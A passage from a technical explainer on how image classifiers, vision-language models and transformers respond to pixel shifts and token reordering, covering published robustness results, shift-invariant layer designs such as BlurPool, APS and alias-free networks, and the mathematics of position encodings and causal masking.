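| Flips and shifts of up to 4 pixels | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Strong augmentation without shifts | 96.4% | 95.1% |
| Strong augmentation with shifts | 97.7% | 97.3% |

The strong augmentation also distorted images, erased parts of them and blended pairs of images. With shifts included, both networks kept their accuracy almost everywhere in the frame, even 8 pixels from the centre, although training shifts never exceeded 4 pixels. The simple augmentation in the second row was enough to make the ResNet almost perfectly tolerant of shifts.

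In the third row, strong augmentation without shifts raised CaiT's accuracy from 77.6 to 95.1 per cent but did not significantly improve its tolerance to shifts. This limits what one can conclude from the correlation that Gruver and colleagues found, because a transformer can become much more accurate without becoming significantly more tolerant, at least to shifts of this size. Gunasekar enlarged the frames to 224 by 224 pixels before the networks processed them, so one pixel in her experiment corresponds to almost five pixels of the network's input.

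The two studies are compatible. When the training images vary little in position, convolution provides shift tolerance that a transformer lacks. This is a good reason to prefer convolution when training on a few thousand centred images. Most published classifiers were trained on large collections with heavy augmentation, and for them the advantage is small or absent.

### Labels and nearest neighbours

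Models trained on large datasets are still sensitive to one-pixel shifts. Shifman and Weiss tested models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by taking 224-by-224-pixel crops from 256-by-256-pixel images and shifting the crop position by one or more pixels. They used only photographs in which every possible crop showed the whole object, so that no shift pushed it out of the frame.

They checked whether the label stayed the same after the shift. They also used the model's embeddings to find the photograph's nearest neighbour among about 1,300 other images of the same class, and checked whether the shifted photograph had the same one. They included the second check because many applications use a model's embeddings without its labels.

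The models included ResNet-50, small and large versions of the convolutional network ConvNeXt, open-CLIP, and DINOv2. Open-CLIP was trained on two billion image-caption pairs, and DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. The table gives the results for one-pixel shifts, with consistency in the "average" columns and worst-case robustness in the "worst case" columns.

| Model | Label, average | Label, worst case | Neighbour, average | Neighbour, worst case |
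|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 96.1% | 89.8% | 83.1% | 59.2% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| open-CLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |

DINOv2's measured stability under one-pixel shifts depends on both what is compared and how failures are counted. The label stayed the same in 97.6 per cent of shifts, and the nearest neighbour in 84.8 per cent. The label stayed the same under every shift for 93.5 per cent of photographs, and the nearest neighbour for only 62.4 per cent.

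There are eight possible one-pixel shifts, including diagonal ones. If each had an independent 15.2 per cent chance of changing a photograph's neighbour, only 27 per cent of photographs would keep the same neighbour under all eight. The actual figure is much higher, so some photographs must be more prone to changes than others.

A changed nearest neighbour doesn't always mean a significant change in the representation, although Shifman and Weiss describe it as one. Among 1,300 photographs of golf balls, two may be almost equally similar to the test image, so a tiny change in the embedding can swap them. The neighbour test is useful for someone building an image search engine, where users would see a different result, but it is weaker evidence of whether a classifier built on the same embeddings would make mistakes.

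However, DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" changed drastically within a few pixels as the crop window slid sideways over a photograph of a golf ball. For a photograph of a black widow spider, the probability oscillated as the window moved. Shifman and Weiss attribute this oscillation to the patches. That is consistent with patch embedding, since after a shift by a whole patch, most of the original patches reappear, one position over.

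The table gives little support for a general ranking of architectures. The large ConvNeXt and DINOv2 have similar accuracy (83.5 and 84.1 per cent), and their label scores are too close to separate with 1,000 photographs. The size of the training set doesn't predict the ranking either, because open-CLIP kept its labels about as often as ResNet-50. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet did worst in the neighbour test, with 71.0 per cent on average and 37.2 per cent in the worst case.

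Larger shifts caused more label changes in every model. When the window could move by up to nine pixels, the share of photographs that kept the same label at every position fell to 84.2 per cent for DINOv2 and 69.8 per cent for ResNet-50.

### Questions about shifted images

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in words. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested such models in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*. In one example, they asked Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model, whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. It answered "yes" for the original picture and "no" after a cyclic shift of two pixels to the left. The probability of its answer changed greatly, so the flip was not due to a near-tie between the two answers.

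The study covered four question sets. The 7,600 questions in NaturalBench are about natural photographs and are unexpectedly hard for models. SeedBench has about 14,000 questions that test skills such as counting and locating objects. TextVQA and DocVQA have 5,000 questions each, about text in photographs and in scanned documents respectively. Each answer is a fixed option or a short phrase, so a program can compare answers directly.

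Each image went through 27 changes. Eight were cyclic horizontal shifts of 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels in either direction. The others cropped or padded the image, shrank it slightly, rotated it by 30 degrees or printed distracting text on it. Rosenfeld and colleagues also reworded the questions and translated them into other languages.

The table shows the results for shifts on NaturalBench. The last column is calculated from the average rate and gives the share of images for which at least one of eight shifts would change the answer, if each shift did so independently.

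| Model | Answers changed, average | Images affected at least once | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 6% | 17% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 8% | 24% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4% | 11% | 28% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 44% |

For every model, failures were concentrated in far fewer images than if they were independent. The larger Qwen model changed its answer on an average of 6 per cent of shifts, or about 0.48 times per image over eight shifts. Only 17 per cent of images had any changed answers, so those images averaged nearly three each. The other 83 per cent kept the same answer under all eight shifts.

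The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were no more stable than the larger Qwen model. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested them on only 560 images, so differences of two percentage points could be due to chance. Some of the changes may also be noise, even though the researchers turned off random sampling.

Comparisons between models also have to account for image size. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels, so a four-pixel shift of an image 1,024 pixels wide moves its content by only about 1.3 pixels. This smaller shift may partly explain why LLaVA-1.5 had the lowest rate.

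Shifts affected some tasks more than others. With the larger Qwen model, they affected 17 per cent of images in DocVQA, 21 per cent in SeedBench and 25 per cent in TextVQA. Within SeedBench, they affected 31 per cent of images for questions about counting or text, but only 14 per cent for questions about the scene as a whole. Counting and reading depend on small details, which a shift moves from one patch to another.

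Higher figures from the same study can mislead without context. At least one of the 27 changes altered GPT-4o's answer for 93 per cent of images, but the printed texts alone did so for 92 per cent. Some of these texts were instructions such as 'Answer "No"', so the result mostly shows that GPT-4o followed or was confused by writing in the image.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o are no longer current models, but repeating the test on a newer one takes only nine runs per question.

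### Stable answers and correct answers

An answer that stays the same under small changes is more likely to be right. The larger Qwen model answered 78.7 per cent of the NaturalBench questions correctly. Its accuracy was 88 per cent on questions where its answer stayed the same under all visual changes, and 91 per cent where the answer also stayed the same under rewording and translation of the question. Only 43 per cent of the questions met this stricter condition.

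These figures also give a rough accuracy for the unstable answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that 71 per cent of questions were visually stable in one table, but another table implies 64 per cent. Depending on which is right, the model answered between 56 and 62 per cent of the remaining questions correctly. Many of these are yes-or-no questions, so the unstable answers were not much better than guesses.

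Stability and correctness probably both reflect the model's confidence, which had a correlation of 0.76 with visual stability. However, 12 per cent of the visually stable answers were wrong.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also used the stability of small open models to predict which answers of Gemini 2.0 Flash were correct. They trained a simple classifier on three quarters of the questions and tested it on the rest. It picked out 40 per cent of Gemini's correct answers, and 92 per cent of the answers it picked were correct. Using Gemini's own confidence scores at the same precision picked out only 21 per cent of the correct answers. A precision of 92 per cent is only 10 percentage points better than picking answers at random, because Gemini was right 82 per cent of the time.

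This method works only to the extent that different models are unstable on the same questions. The correlation between two open models' patterns of visual stability was modest, ranging from 0.11 to 0.35, and was highest for the two Qwen models. A small model's instability is therefore a usable sign that a question is hard, but it doesn't show which images will make a larger model change its answer.

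## Networks designed to be shift-invariant

The networks tested so far use ordinary strides and patches, so their tolerance to most shifts comes from training. Since 2019, researchers have also redesigned the layers. The mildest redesign only makes the output change less often. Others guarantee, for any weights, that the output stays the same under every cyclic shift by whole pixels, or even by fractions of a pixel. Crop shifts are harder because they bring in new content at the edge, and the best guarantee for them is probabilistic.

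### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang proposed BlurPool, which splits each strided layer into a layer with stride 1 and a subsampling step, with a fixed blur between them. The table shows how this changes his row of eight values under max-pooling, using blur weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
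| Larger of two neighbours | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
| Blur | 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 | 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 |
| Every other value | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

Without the blur, the last row would be 0 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 1. The blurred results still differ, but both average 0.75, so global average pooling at this point would remove the difference. After any blur, a nonlinear layer before the pooling can still make the averages differ.

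BlurPool makes a network less sensitive to shifts, though not fully invariant. With the blur weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, consistency under crop shifts on ImageNet rose from 89.2 to 91.3 per cent for a 50-layer ResNet, a larger gain than from doubling the number of layers. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2 to 77.0 per cent, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information. The widest blur he tested added 12 per cent to the running time of a VGG network. He left the first strided convolution of the ResNets unblurred because running it at stride 1 on the full image would take too much computation.

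Zhang also let training adjust the blur weights. On CIFAR-10, consistency fell from 98.4 to 97.3 per cent, while accuracy stayed about the same. Training rewards correct labels, which the network could produce without keeping the blur intact.

Blurring helps with equivariance too. Zhang tested a network that turns a diagram of a building's front into a realistic picture. As the diagram shifted sideways, one generated window changed from two vertical bars to one and back to two. With blurring, the window kept the same pattern.

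### Choosing the sampling grid from the content

A layer with stride 2 can keep the values on either of two grids, the even positions or the odd positions. An ordinary layer always keeps the even grid. Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive polyphase sampling (APS) instead adds up the squares of the values on each grid and keeps the grid with the larger sum. In this example, positions count from 0 and the sums of squares are in brackets.

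| Cyclic shift | Row | Even positions | Odd positions | APS keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0 5 1 0 2 1 | 0 1 2 (5) | 5 0 1 (26) | 5 0 1 |
| 1 pixel | 1 0 5 1 0 2 | 1 5 0 (26) | 0 1 2 (5) | 1 5 0 |
| 2 pixels | 2 1 0 5 1 0 | 2 0 1 (5) | 1 5 0 (26) | 1 5 0 |

APS keeps 5 0 1 before the one-pixel shift and 1 5 0 after it. These are shifted copies of each other, so they have the same average.

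The same holds for any row z of even length. Write e(n) = z(2n) for the values at even positions and o(n) = z(2n + 1) for those at odd positions. A one-pixel shift to the right gives

e'(n) = z(2n − 1) = o(n − 1)

o'(n) = z(2n) = e(n)

The shift swaps the two sets of values and moves one of them by one cell. Neither change affects a sum of squares, so APS keeps the same values, possibly shifted. The next layer receives the same feature map or a shifted copy of it, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer until global pooling removes the shift. Nonlinear functions don't break the invariance, because they act on identical values.

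Subsampling an image with stride 2 can use any of four grids. All feature maps in a layer must use the same one, so APS chooses it by summing the squared values on each grid over all the maps. ResNets also have shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers. If a shortcut subsamples, it must use the grid that APS chose for the main branch.

Chaman and Dokmanić trained 18-layer ResNets with wrap-around borders on ImageNet, without shifting the training images. Under random cyclic shifts, consistency was 80.4 per cent for the unmodified network, 87.9 per cent with the strongest blur and 100 per cent with APS. On CIFAR-10, networks with APS were perfectly consistent even before training. APS increased the time for a forward pass (one run of the network on an image) from 8.2 to 11.9 milliseconds.

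The guarantee also holds for images unlike the training data. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, consistency fell from 97.8 to 84.9 per cent in a network trained on shifted images and from 98.2 to 89.2 per cent in one with blurring. With APS, consistency stayed at 100 per cent, although accuracy fell to 45 per cent.

APS can fail when two grids have equal sums, because its choice then depends on the order in which the program compares them. This affected 2 of 50,000 ImageNet images in one network and 10 in another. Odd image sizes also break the relation. Consistency was 98.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 images cropped to 30 by 30 pixels, which produce odd-sized feature maps inside the network. It was 95.1 per cent with zero padding and crop shifts, no better than with the strongest blur alone.

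### Extending the guarantee to fractions of a pixel

When a camera moves, the image rarely shifts by a whole number of pixels. We can define a fractional shift by treating the pixels in a row as samples of a smooth curve with no frequencies above the sampling limit, and reading the curve's values between the original positions. For example, the pixels 1 0 −1 0 are samples of a cosine, and shifting the cosine right by half a pixel gives 0.71 0.71 −0.71 −0.71. Neither grid now holds the old values, so the argument for APS doesn't apply.

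Nonlinear functions with a sharp bend can also break shift invariance. For the signal 1 0 −1 0, setting negative values to zero gives 1 0 0 0 before the half-pixel shift and 0.71 0.71 0 0 after it, so the sum changes from 1 to 1.41. Squaring gives 1 0 1 0 before the shift and 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 after it, and the sum stays at 2. A sharp bend creates frequencies without an upper limit, so some always exceed what the pixels can represent. A polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d, so a designer can ensure in advance that the pixels can represent the new frequencies.

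*Alias-Free Convnets* uses this to build a network called AFC, whose nonlinear function is a polynomial of degree 2 with trainable coefficients. The general method for degree d has four steps:

1. Interpolate the feature map so that it has (d + 1)/2 times as many samples in each direction.
2. Apply the polynomial to each sample.
3. Remove all frequencies above the original limit.
4. Return to the original number of samples.

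For degree 2, step 1 gives 1.5 times as many samples. The original limit is half a cycle per pixel, or a third of a cycle per new sample. Squaring can double this to two thirds, which exceeds the new limit of one half. Aliasing turns a frequency f between one half and two thirds into 1 − f, which lies between one third and one half. Step 3 removes exactly that range. The remaining frequencies are correct, and the whole operation commutes with fractional shifts.

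AFC is based on ConvNeXt and has wrap-around borders. Before each subsampling step, it uses a Fourier transform to remove high frequencies completely, whereas BlurPool only weakens them. ConvNeXt normally rescales the features at each position by their own standard deviation. This also breaks fractional equivariance, so AFC uses one standard deviation for the whole layer. The table compares AFC on ImageNet with two other ConvNeXt networks that have wrap-around borders.

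| | Unmodified | APS | AFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.1% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | 94.8% | 99.998% | 100% |
| Consistency, half-pixel shifts | 92.0% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Correct under every half-pixel-grid shift | 73.7% | 79.7% | 81.0% |
| Training time | 84 hours | 93 hours | 418 hours |
| Time per image | 1.39 ms | 1.56 ms | 9.16 ms |

AFC loses about one percentage point of accuracy on unshifted images, but it is the most accurate of the three when an adversary can choose the shift. With all the other changes in place but no interpolation around the polynomial nonlinear function, consistency was 97.0 per cent. Adding the interpolation raised consistency to 100 per cent and accuracy from 80.7 to 81.0 per cent, so the drop in accuracy doesn't seem to come from invariance itself. Changing the normalisation caused the largest part of the drop.

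AFC's main drawback is that it takes nearly seven times as long per image as the unmodified network, mostly because of the repeated interpolation. Faster code could narrow the gap.

### Shift-invariant vision transformers

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues adapted the polyphase method to vision transformers. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, there are 256 ways to place the patch grid. If the model chooses the placement based on the image content, any whole-pixel cyclic shift of the image produces the same patches in a different cyclic order. The model must make a similar choice for attention windows and merging steps, and its position encodings must treat the two ends of a row as neighbours. Shifman and Weiss quote a consistency of 99.98 per cent and an accuracy of 79.9 per cent for the SwinV2 version, and 100 per cent and 77.5 per cent for the MViTv2 version.

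Choosing the grid doesn't help with fractional shifts, for the same reason as in APS. Standard self-attention adds another obstacle because the softmax is nonlinear. The softmax divides by a sum of exponentials over all tokens. If the scores for four tokens are 1, 0, −1 and 0, that sum is 5.09. After a half-token shift, the scores are 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 and −0.71, and the sum is 5.04, so all the attention weights change slightly.

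Michaeli and Soudry avoid this by changing the order of the calculation. Let Q, K and V be tables with the queries, keys and values of all N tokens, one row per token and one column per feature. Standard attention first compares every token with every other, which gives an N-by-N table, and applies the softmax to it. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and first computes

M = KᵀV

M has one entry for each pair of a key feature a and a value feature b:

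M(a, b) = Σ k(i, a) · v(i, b)

The sum runs over all tokens i. A cyclic shift by whole tokens only changes the order of the terms. For a fractional shift, Michaeli and Soudry rewrite the sum with Parseval's theorem, which says that it can equally be computed from the Fourier transforms of the two columns:

M(a, b) = (1/N) Σ K̂(ω, a) · V̂(ω, b)*

Here ω runs over the frequencies and the star marks the complex conjugate. A shift multiplies both transforms by the same factor of absolute value 1, and the conjugate makes the two factors cancel, so M stays the same. For example, with 1 0 −1 0 as both the key column and the value column, the products add up to 2. After a half-token shift, each of the four products is 0.5, so the sum is still 2.

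The layer outputs QM. Each column of QM is a weighted sum of the columns of Q, with weights from M. The columns of Q shift with the image and the weights don't change, so the output shifts too.

Cross-covariance attention, which the vision transformer XCiT already used, has the same property. It compares features with each other by computing KᵀQ, applies a softmax to that table, and multiplies the values by the result. The softmax preserves the property because the shift does not change the table.

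Michaeli and Soudry built their Alias-Free ViT on XCiT. A single blur before a stride of 16 would have removed most of the fine detail, so they turned the image into tokens gradually, using several small strides with a low-pass filter before each. They also removed the position encodings, which slightly raised accuracy on its own. They compared the model with an unmodified XCiT and a polyphase version on ImageNet, using cyclic shifts.

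| Model | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, unmodified | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | – |
| Nano, polyphase | 68.4% | 100.0% | 87.5% | – |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | – |
| Small, unmodified | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Small, polyphase | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

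The alias-free models fall short of 100 per cent consistency because they keep GELU, the usual nonlinear function in transformers. Interpolating around GELU reduces the aliasing it causes but does not eliminate it. In a separate comparison on the nano model, replacing GELU with polynomials everywhere raised half-pixel consistency from 98.4 to 99.6 per cent but lowered accuracy from 70.4 to 65.8 per cent. For most uses, the gain is unlikely to be worth the loss.

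The results don't clearly show that built-in invariance helps most when training data are scarce. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the small alias-free model was less accurate than the unmodified one when trained from scratch (83.4 against 85.3 per cent). When both were first trained on ImageNet, the alias-free model was only slightly more accurate (85.8 against 85.6 per cent).

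### Where cyclic guarantees end

Cyclic shifts occur in practice. *Alias-Free Convnets* gives the example of a panoramic camera, whose images wrap around horizontally, so turning the camera shifts them cyclically. In a retinal scan with a uniform black background, moving the retina within the frame also looks the same as a cyclic shift.

Shifting a crop sideways by one pixel is equivalent to shifting the image cyclically and then replacing the column that wrapped around, which is 224 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. The new column usually differs from the one it replaces because most photographs have different content at opposite edges. The cyclic shift can't change AFC's output, so any change must come from the new pixels. No design can guarantee the same correct label for every crop shift, because a large enough shift moves the object out of the frame.

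Shifman and Weiss also ran their crop-shift test on AFC. At least one crop shift of a single pixel changed the nearest neighbour for 10.2 per cent of the photographs and the label for 2.7 per cent. Both rates were about four times as high for an unmodified ConvNeXt of the same size. The design therefore helps with shifts it was not built for, although its guarantee does not cover them.

The guarantee for fractional shifts also assumes that the shift is made with the smooth-curve interpolation described above. Camera lenses remove high frequencies in a way that roughly fits this assumption, but nonlinear processing inside the camera can violate it.

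### Selecting the same crop after a shift

Shifman and Weiss propose a different method for crop shifts, called robust inference by crop selection. It leaves the network as it is and changes only the part of the image that the network receives. Given an image of n by n pixels, it works as follows:

1. Consider every possible crop of k by k pixels.
2. Give each crop a score that depends only on its pixels.
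3. Discard every crop that doesn't score higher than all eight of its neighbours, along with the crops at the edge.
4. Run the network on the crop with the highest remaining score.

If a small camera movement shifts the image by one pixel, most of the same crops are still available. The same crop usually scores highest again, and the network then receives exactly the same pixels. The score doesn't have to locate the object. One version of the score multiplies the crop by fixed random weights, adds up the products and takes the remainder after division by a constant. The other uses a filter with a positive centre and a negative surround, which gives high scores to crops with a bright region in the middle.

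The number of shared crops gives a bound on worst-case robustness. Let m = n − k + 1 be the number of crop positions in each direction, and let Δ be the largest allowed shift. All versions of the image together contain (m + 2Δ)² different crops, of which (m − 2Δ)² appear in every version. If the highest score is equally likely to fall on any crop, then

worst-case robustness ≥ ((m − 2Δ)/(m + 2Δ))²

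Shifman and Weiss used n = 224 and k = 140, so m is 85. For one-pixel shifts, the bound is (83/87)², or 91 per cent. For shifts of up to nine pixels, it falls to 42 per cent. The equal-likelihood assumption is an idealisation, because neighbouring crops of a real photograph have similar content and often similar scores.

The next table gives measured results for one-pixel crop shifts. Crop selection used the centre-surround filter, and the last two columns show worst-case robustness.

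| Model | Accuracy | Same nearest neighbour | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 93.5% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 78.3% | 59.2% | 89.8% |
| ConvNeXt, tiny, with crop selection | 72.9% | 94.3% | 97.9% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 89.8% | 97.3% |

The gain for nearest neighbours is large and needs no retraining. But each 140-by-140 crop covers only 39 per cent of the image, which reduced accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for DINOv2 and 5.4 for the small ConvNeXt. The paper's abstract mentions a loss of only 1 per cent, which is roughly right for DINOv2 but not for ConvNeXt.

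AFC is also a small ConvNeXt, so those two rows allow a fairer comparison of the methods. Crop selection was more robust to one-pixel shifts but less accurate. For shifts of up to nine pixels, AFC kept its label for 87.7 per cent of photographs, compared with 83.0 per cent for ConvNeXt with crop selection.

The method can also handle cyclic shifts if step 1 includes crops that wrap around the edges. An image and its shifted copy then contain exactly the same crops, so the method selects the same one however far the image is shifted. Shifman and Weiss report 100 per cent consistency for whole-pixel cyclic shifts this way, with an accuracy of 83.9 per cent for DINOv2. They list AFC's accuracy as 82.1 per cent, but *Alias-Free Convnets* gives that figure for the APS network and 81.0 per cent for AFC.

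### Turning the guarantees into tests of the code

When a guarantee holds for any weights, testers can check an exact relation using an untrained network and random images. In the table below, every layer with a filter wraps around at the borders, and all comparisons allow for rounding error.

| Design | Exact relation | Fault that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| BlurPool, one layer with stride 2 | The average of the output stays the same after a one-pixel cyclic shift | Blur placed after the subsampling step |
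| APS | The network's scores stay the same after any whole-pixel cyclic shift | A shortcut that uses its own grid |
| AFC | Each feature map moves by the matching fraction after a half-pixel cyclic shift | A nonlinear function without interpolation |
| Linear attention, one layer | The output moves by half a token when the input does | A softmax over the tokens |
| Crop selection | If the same crop wins after a shift, the output is identical | A score that uses the crop's position, or a random step in the network |

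The relation for BlurPool covers only the blur and the subsampling, and it follows from the blur's weights. These weights must cancel one-pixel stripes, as 1, 2, 1 does because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. For both BlurPool and APS, image width and height must be even at every layer with stride 2. APS also needs source images with varied content, since all grids have equal sums on a blank image.

For crop selection, the tester should record the position of the selected crop. A score that wrongly depends on position may pick different crops after a shift, and the relation in the table would then never apply. With wrap-around crops, the tester can also check that the selected crop moves by exactly the same distance as the image.

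*Alias-Free Convnets* describes a layer-by-layer test for fractional shifts. The test runs the network on an image and on a copy shifted by half a pixel, interpolates each layer's outputs to the size of the image, and compares them. The differences were negligible in AFC but above 50 per cent in every layer of the unmodified and APS networks. The first layer with a clear difference shows where the fault is. Comparing only labels would be much less sensitive, since the version of AFC without interpolation still gave the same label 97 per cent of the time.

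A half-pixel test also needs inputs with no pattern that the shift would erase. Shifting the row 1 −1 1 −1 by half a pixel gives 0 0 0 0, because the new samples fall where the curve through the original ones crosses zero. Even a correct network may then give a different output. Random images contain this alternating pattern, so the tester should remove the highest horizontal and vertical frequencies before making the shifted copy.

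## Self-attention, position encodings and the causal mask

Self-attention is permutation-equivariant only without position information. Position encodings are designed to break this symmetry, and the causal mask, which stops a language model from using later tokens, breaks it as a side effect. Each addition leaves some other exact relation in place, which a tester can use to check the code.

### Reordering the tokens reorders the outputs

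A self-attention layer computes softmax(QKᵀ)V, where Q, K and V are again the tables of queries, keys and values. This formula omits the constant that scales the scores. The layer applies the softmax to each row of scores separately.

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a table by P on the left reorders its rows, and multiplying by Pᵀ on the right reorders its columns in the same way. Pᵀ reverses the reordering done by P, so PᵀP is the identity matrix.

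Reordering the tokens turns Q, K and V into PQ, PK and PV, so the scores become PQKᵀPᵀ. The softmax divides each exponential by the sum of its row, and that sum doesn't depend on the order of the entries. The new weights are therefore the old weights with rows and columns reordered:

softmax(PQKᵀPᵀ) = P softmax(QKᵀ) Pᵀ

Multiplying by the reordered values gives

softmax(PQKᵀPᵀ)PV = P softmax(QKᵀ)PᵀPV = P softmax(QKᵀ)V

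which is the original output in the new order.

Here is an example with one number for each query, key and value.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| bites | 2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| man | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The key 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which keeps the exponentials simple. For "dog", the exponentials of the three scores are 1, 2 and 1, so the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and the output is 3 + 0 + 6 = 9. For "bites", the exponentials are 1, 4 and 1, and the output is 6. For "man", all weights are 1/3, and the output is 12. "Dog bites man" therefore gives 9, 6, 12. "Man bites dog" gives 12, 6, 9, because each token still averages the same values with the same weights.

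The other parts of a transformer apply the same function to each token separately, so a stack of layers is equivariant too. This is a serious problem for a model that fills in blanks. If a sentence has two blanks, both enter the model as the same vector, so swapping them leaves the input unchanged, and therefore the outputs as well. By equivariance, the swap must also exchange the outputs at the two blanks, so those outputs are equal and the model predicts the same word for both.

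Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained such a model with and without position encodings. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, was 4.06 with learned encodings and 147.18 without any.

### Absolute and relative encodings

A learned absolute encoding adds a vector p(i) to whichever token stands at index i. If e(i) is the token's own vector and M combines the query and key maps, the score between tokens i and j has four parts:

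e(i)ᵀMe(j) + e(i)ᵀMp(j) + p(i)ᵀMe(j) + p(i)ᵀMp(j)

If the tokens change places while the index vectors p(i) stay where they are, each token that moves is combined with a different index vector, so permutation equivariance is lost. The model learns each p(i) separately, so nothing in the design makes the vectors for positions 5 and 6 relate to each other as those for positions 105 and 106 do.

A relative encoding leaves the token vectors alone and adds a number to the score that depends only on the distance:

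score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) + b(i − j)

In the language model T5, b is a learned table. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) describes the table as having 32 entries. Each short distance has its own entry, longer distances share entries, and all distances of 128 tokens or more use the same one. Another method, ALiBi, subtracts a fixed multiple of the distance from the attention score. With a multiple of 1/2, the score of a token ten places back falls by 5, which divides its exponential by about 148.

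Both methods break permutation equivariance, because moving tokens changes the distances between them. But adding the same constant to every index changes nothing, since (i + c) − (j + c) = i − j.

### Rotary encodings

Most openly available language models now use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's index before taking the dot product. For vectors of two numbers, let R(a) be a rotation by the angle a. Transposing a rotation reverses it, and successive rotations add up, so

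(R(iθ)q) · (R(jθ)k) = qᵀR(iθ)ᵀR(jθ)k = qᵀR((j − i)θ)k

Rotary encodings rotate the query and key according to their own positions, but the dot product depends on those positions only through their difference. For example, let q and k both be (1, 0), and let the rotation per position, θ, be 30 degrees. At positions 2 and 4, the rotated vectors point to 60 and 120 degrees, and their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. At positions 102 and 104, they point to 180 and 240 degrees after subtracting full turns, and the dot product is again 0.5.

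Real models split longer vectors into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair at its own speed. The fastest pair typically turns by one radian per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian.

The direction of the distance matters as well as its size. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) reports that a causal model for scoring reasoning steps did no better than chance when its input was reversed, which flips the sign of every distance. The paper attributes this to RoPE, but the model had also never been trained on reversed text, which might by itself explain the result.

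### The causal mask

A language model that generates text learns to predict the next token, so each token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The causal mask enforces this by setting the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The next table applies the mask to the example above, still without position encoding.

| | Output for "dog" | Output for "bites" | Output for "man" |
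|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, either order | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Mask, "dog bites man" | 12 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Mask, "man bites dog" | 9 | 4.8 | 24 |

The first token attends only to itself, so its output is its own value. The output for "bites" is the average of its own value and that of whichever noun comes before it. The last token attends to the whole sentence, so its output is the same as without a mask.

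In a single layer, the last token's output still doesn't depend on the order of the tokens before it. For example, the first-layer output for "man" is 12 in both "dog bites man" and "bites dog man". But the outputs for the earlier tokens differ. In the first sentence, "dog" has 12 and "bites" has 2.4, while in the second, "bites" has 0 and "dog" has 4. If a second layer averages all three outputs, "man" gets 8.8 in the first sentence and 5.3 in the second. From the second layer on, the input from each earlier token summarizes everything up to its own position, and that summary depends on the order.

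That most next-token predictions are made at the end of a long prefix doesn't matter here, because real models have dozens of layers.

### Models trained without position encodings

Haviv and colleagues tested whether models can learn to use this information. They trained causal language models with 1.3 billion parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text, and varied only the position encoding.

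| Encoding | Perplexity on the Pile | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 20.97 |
| Learned absolute | 13.05 | 20.42 |
| Sine and cosine | 12.93 | 20.16 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 19.71 |

The WikiText-103 models were smaller and trained on Wikipedia articles. The model without encodings was always slightly worse, but the drop was far smaller than in the fill-in-the-blank model, whose performance collapsed. Haviv and colleagues also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen word, and the average loss on that word rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model depends heavily on token order.

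They also trained small classifiers to read each token's position from the model's internal vectors. The input vectors contained no position information, but by the middle layers the classifiers did about as well as they did on the model with learned encodings. The classifiers were more accurate near the beginning of the text than further on.

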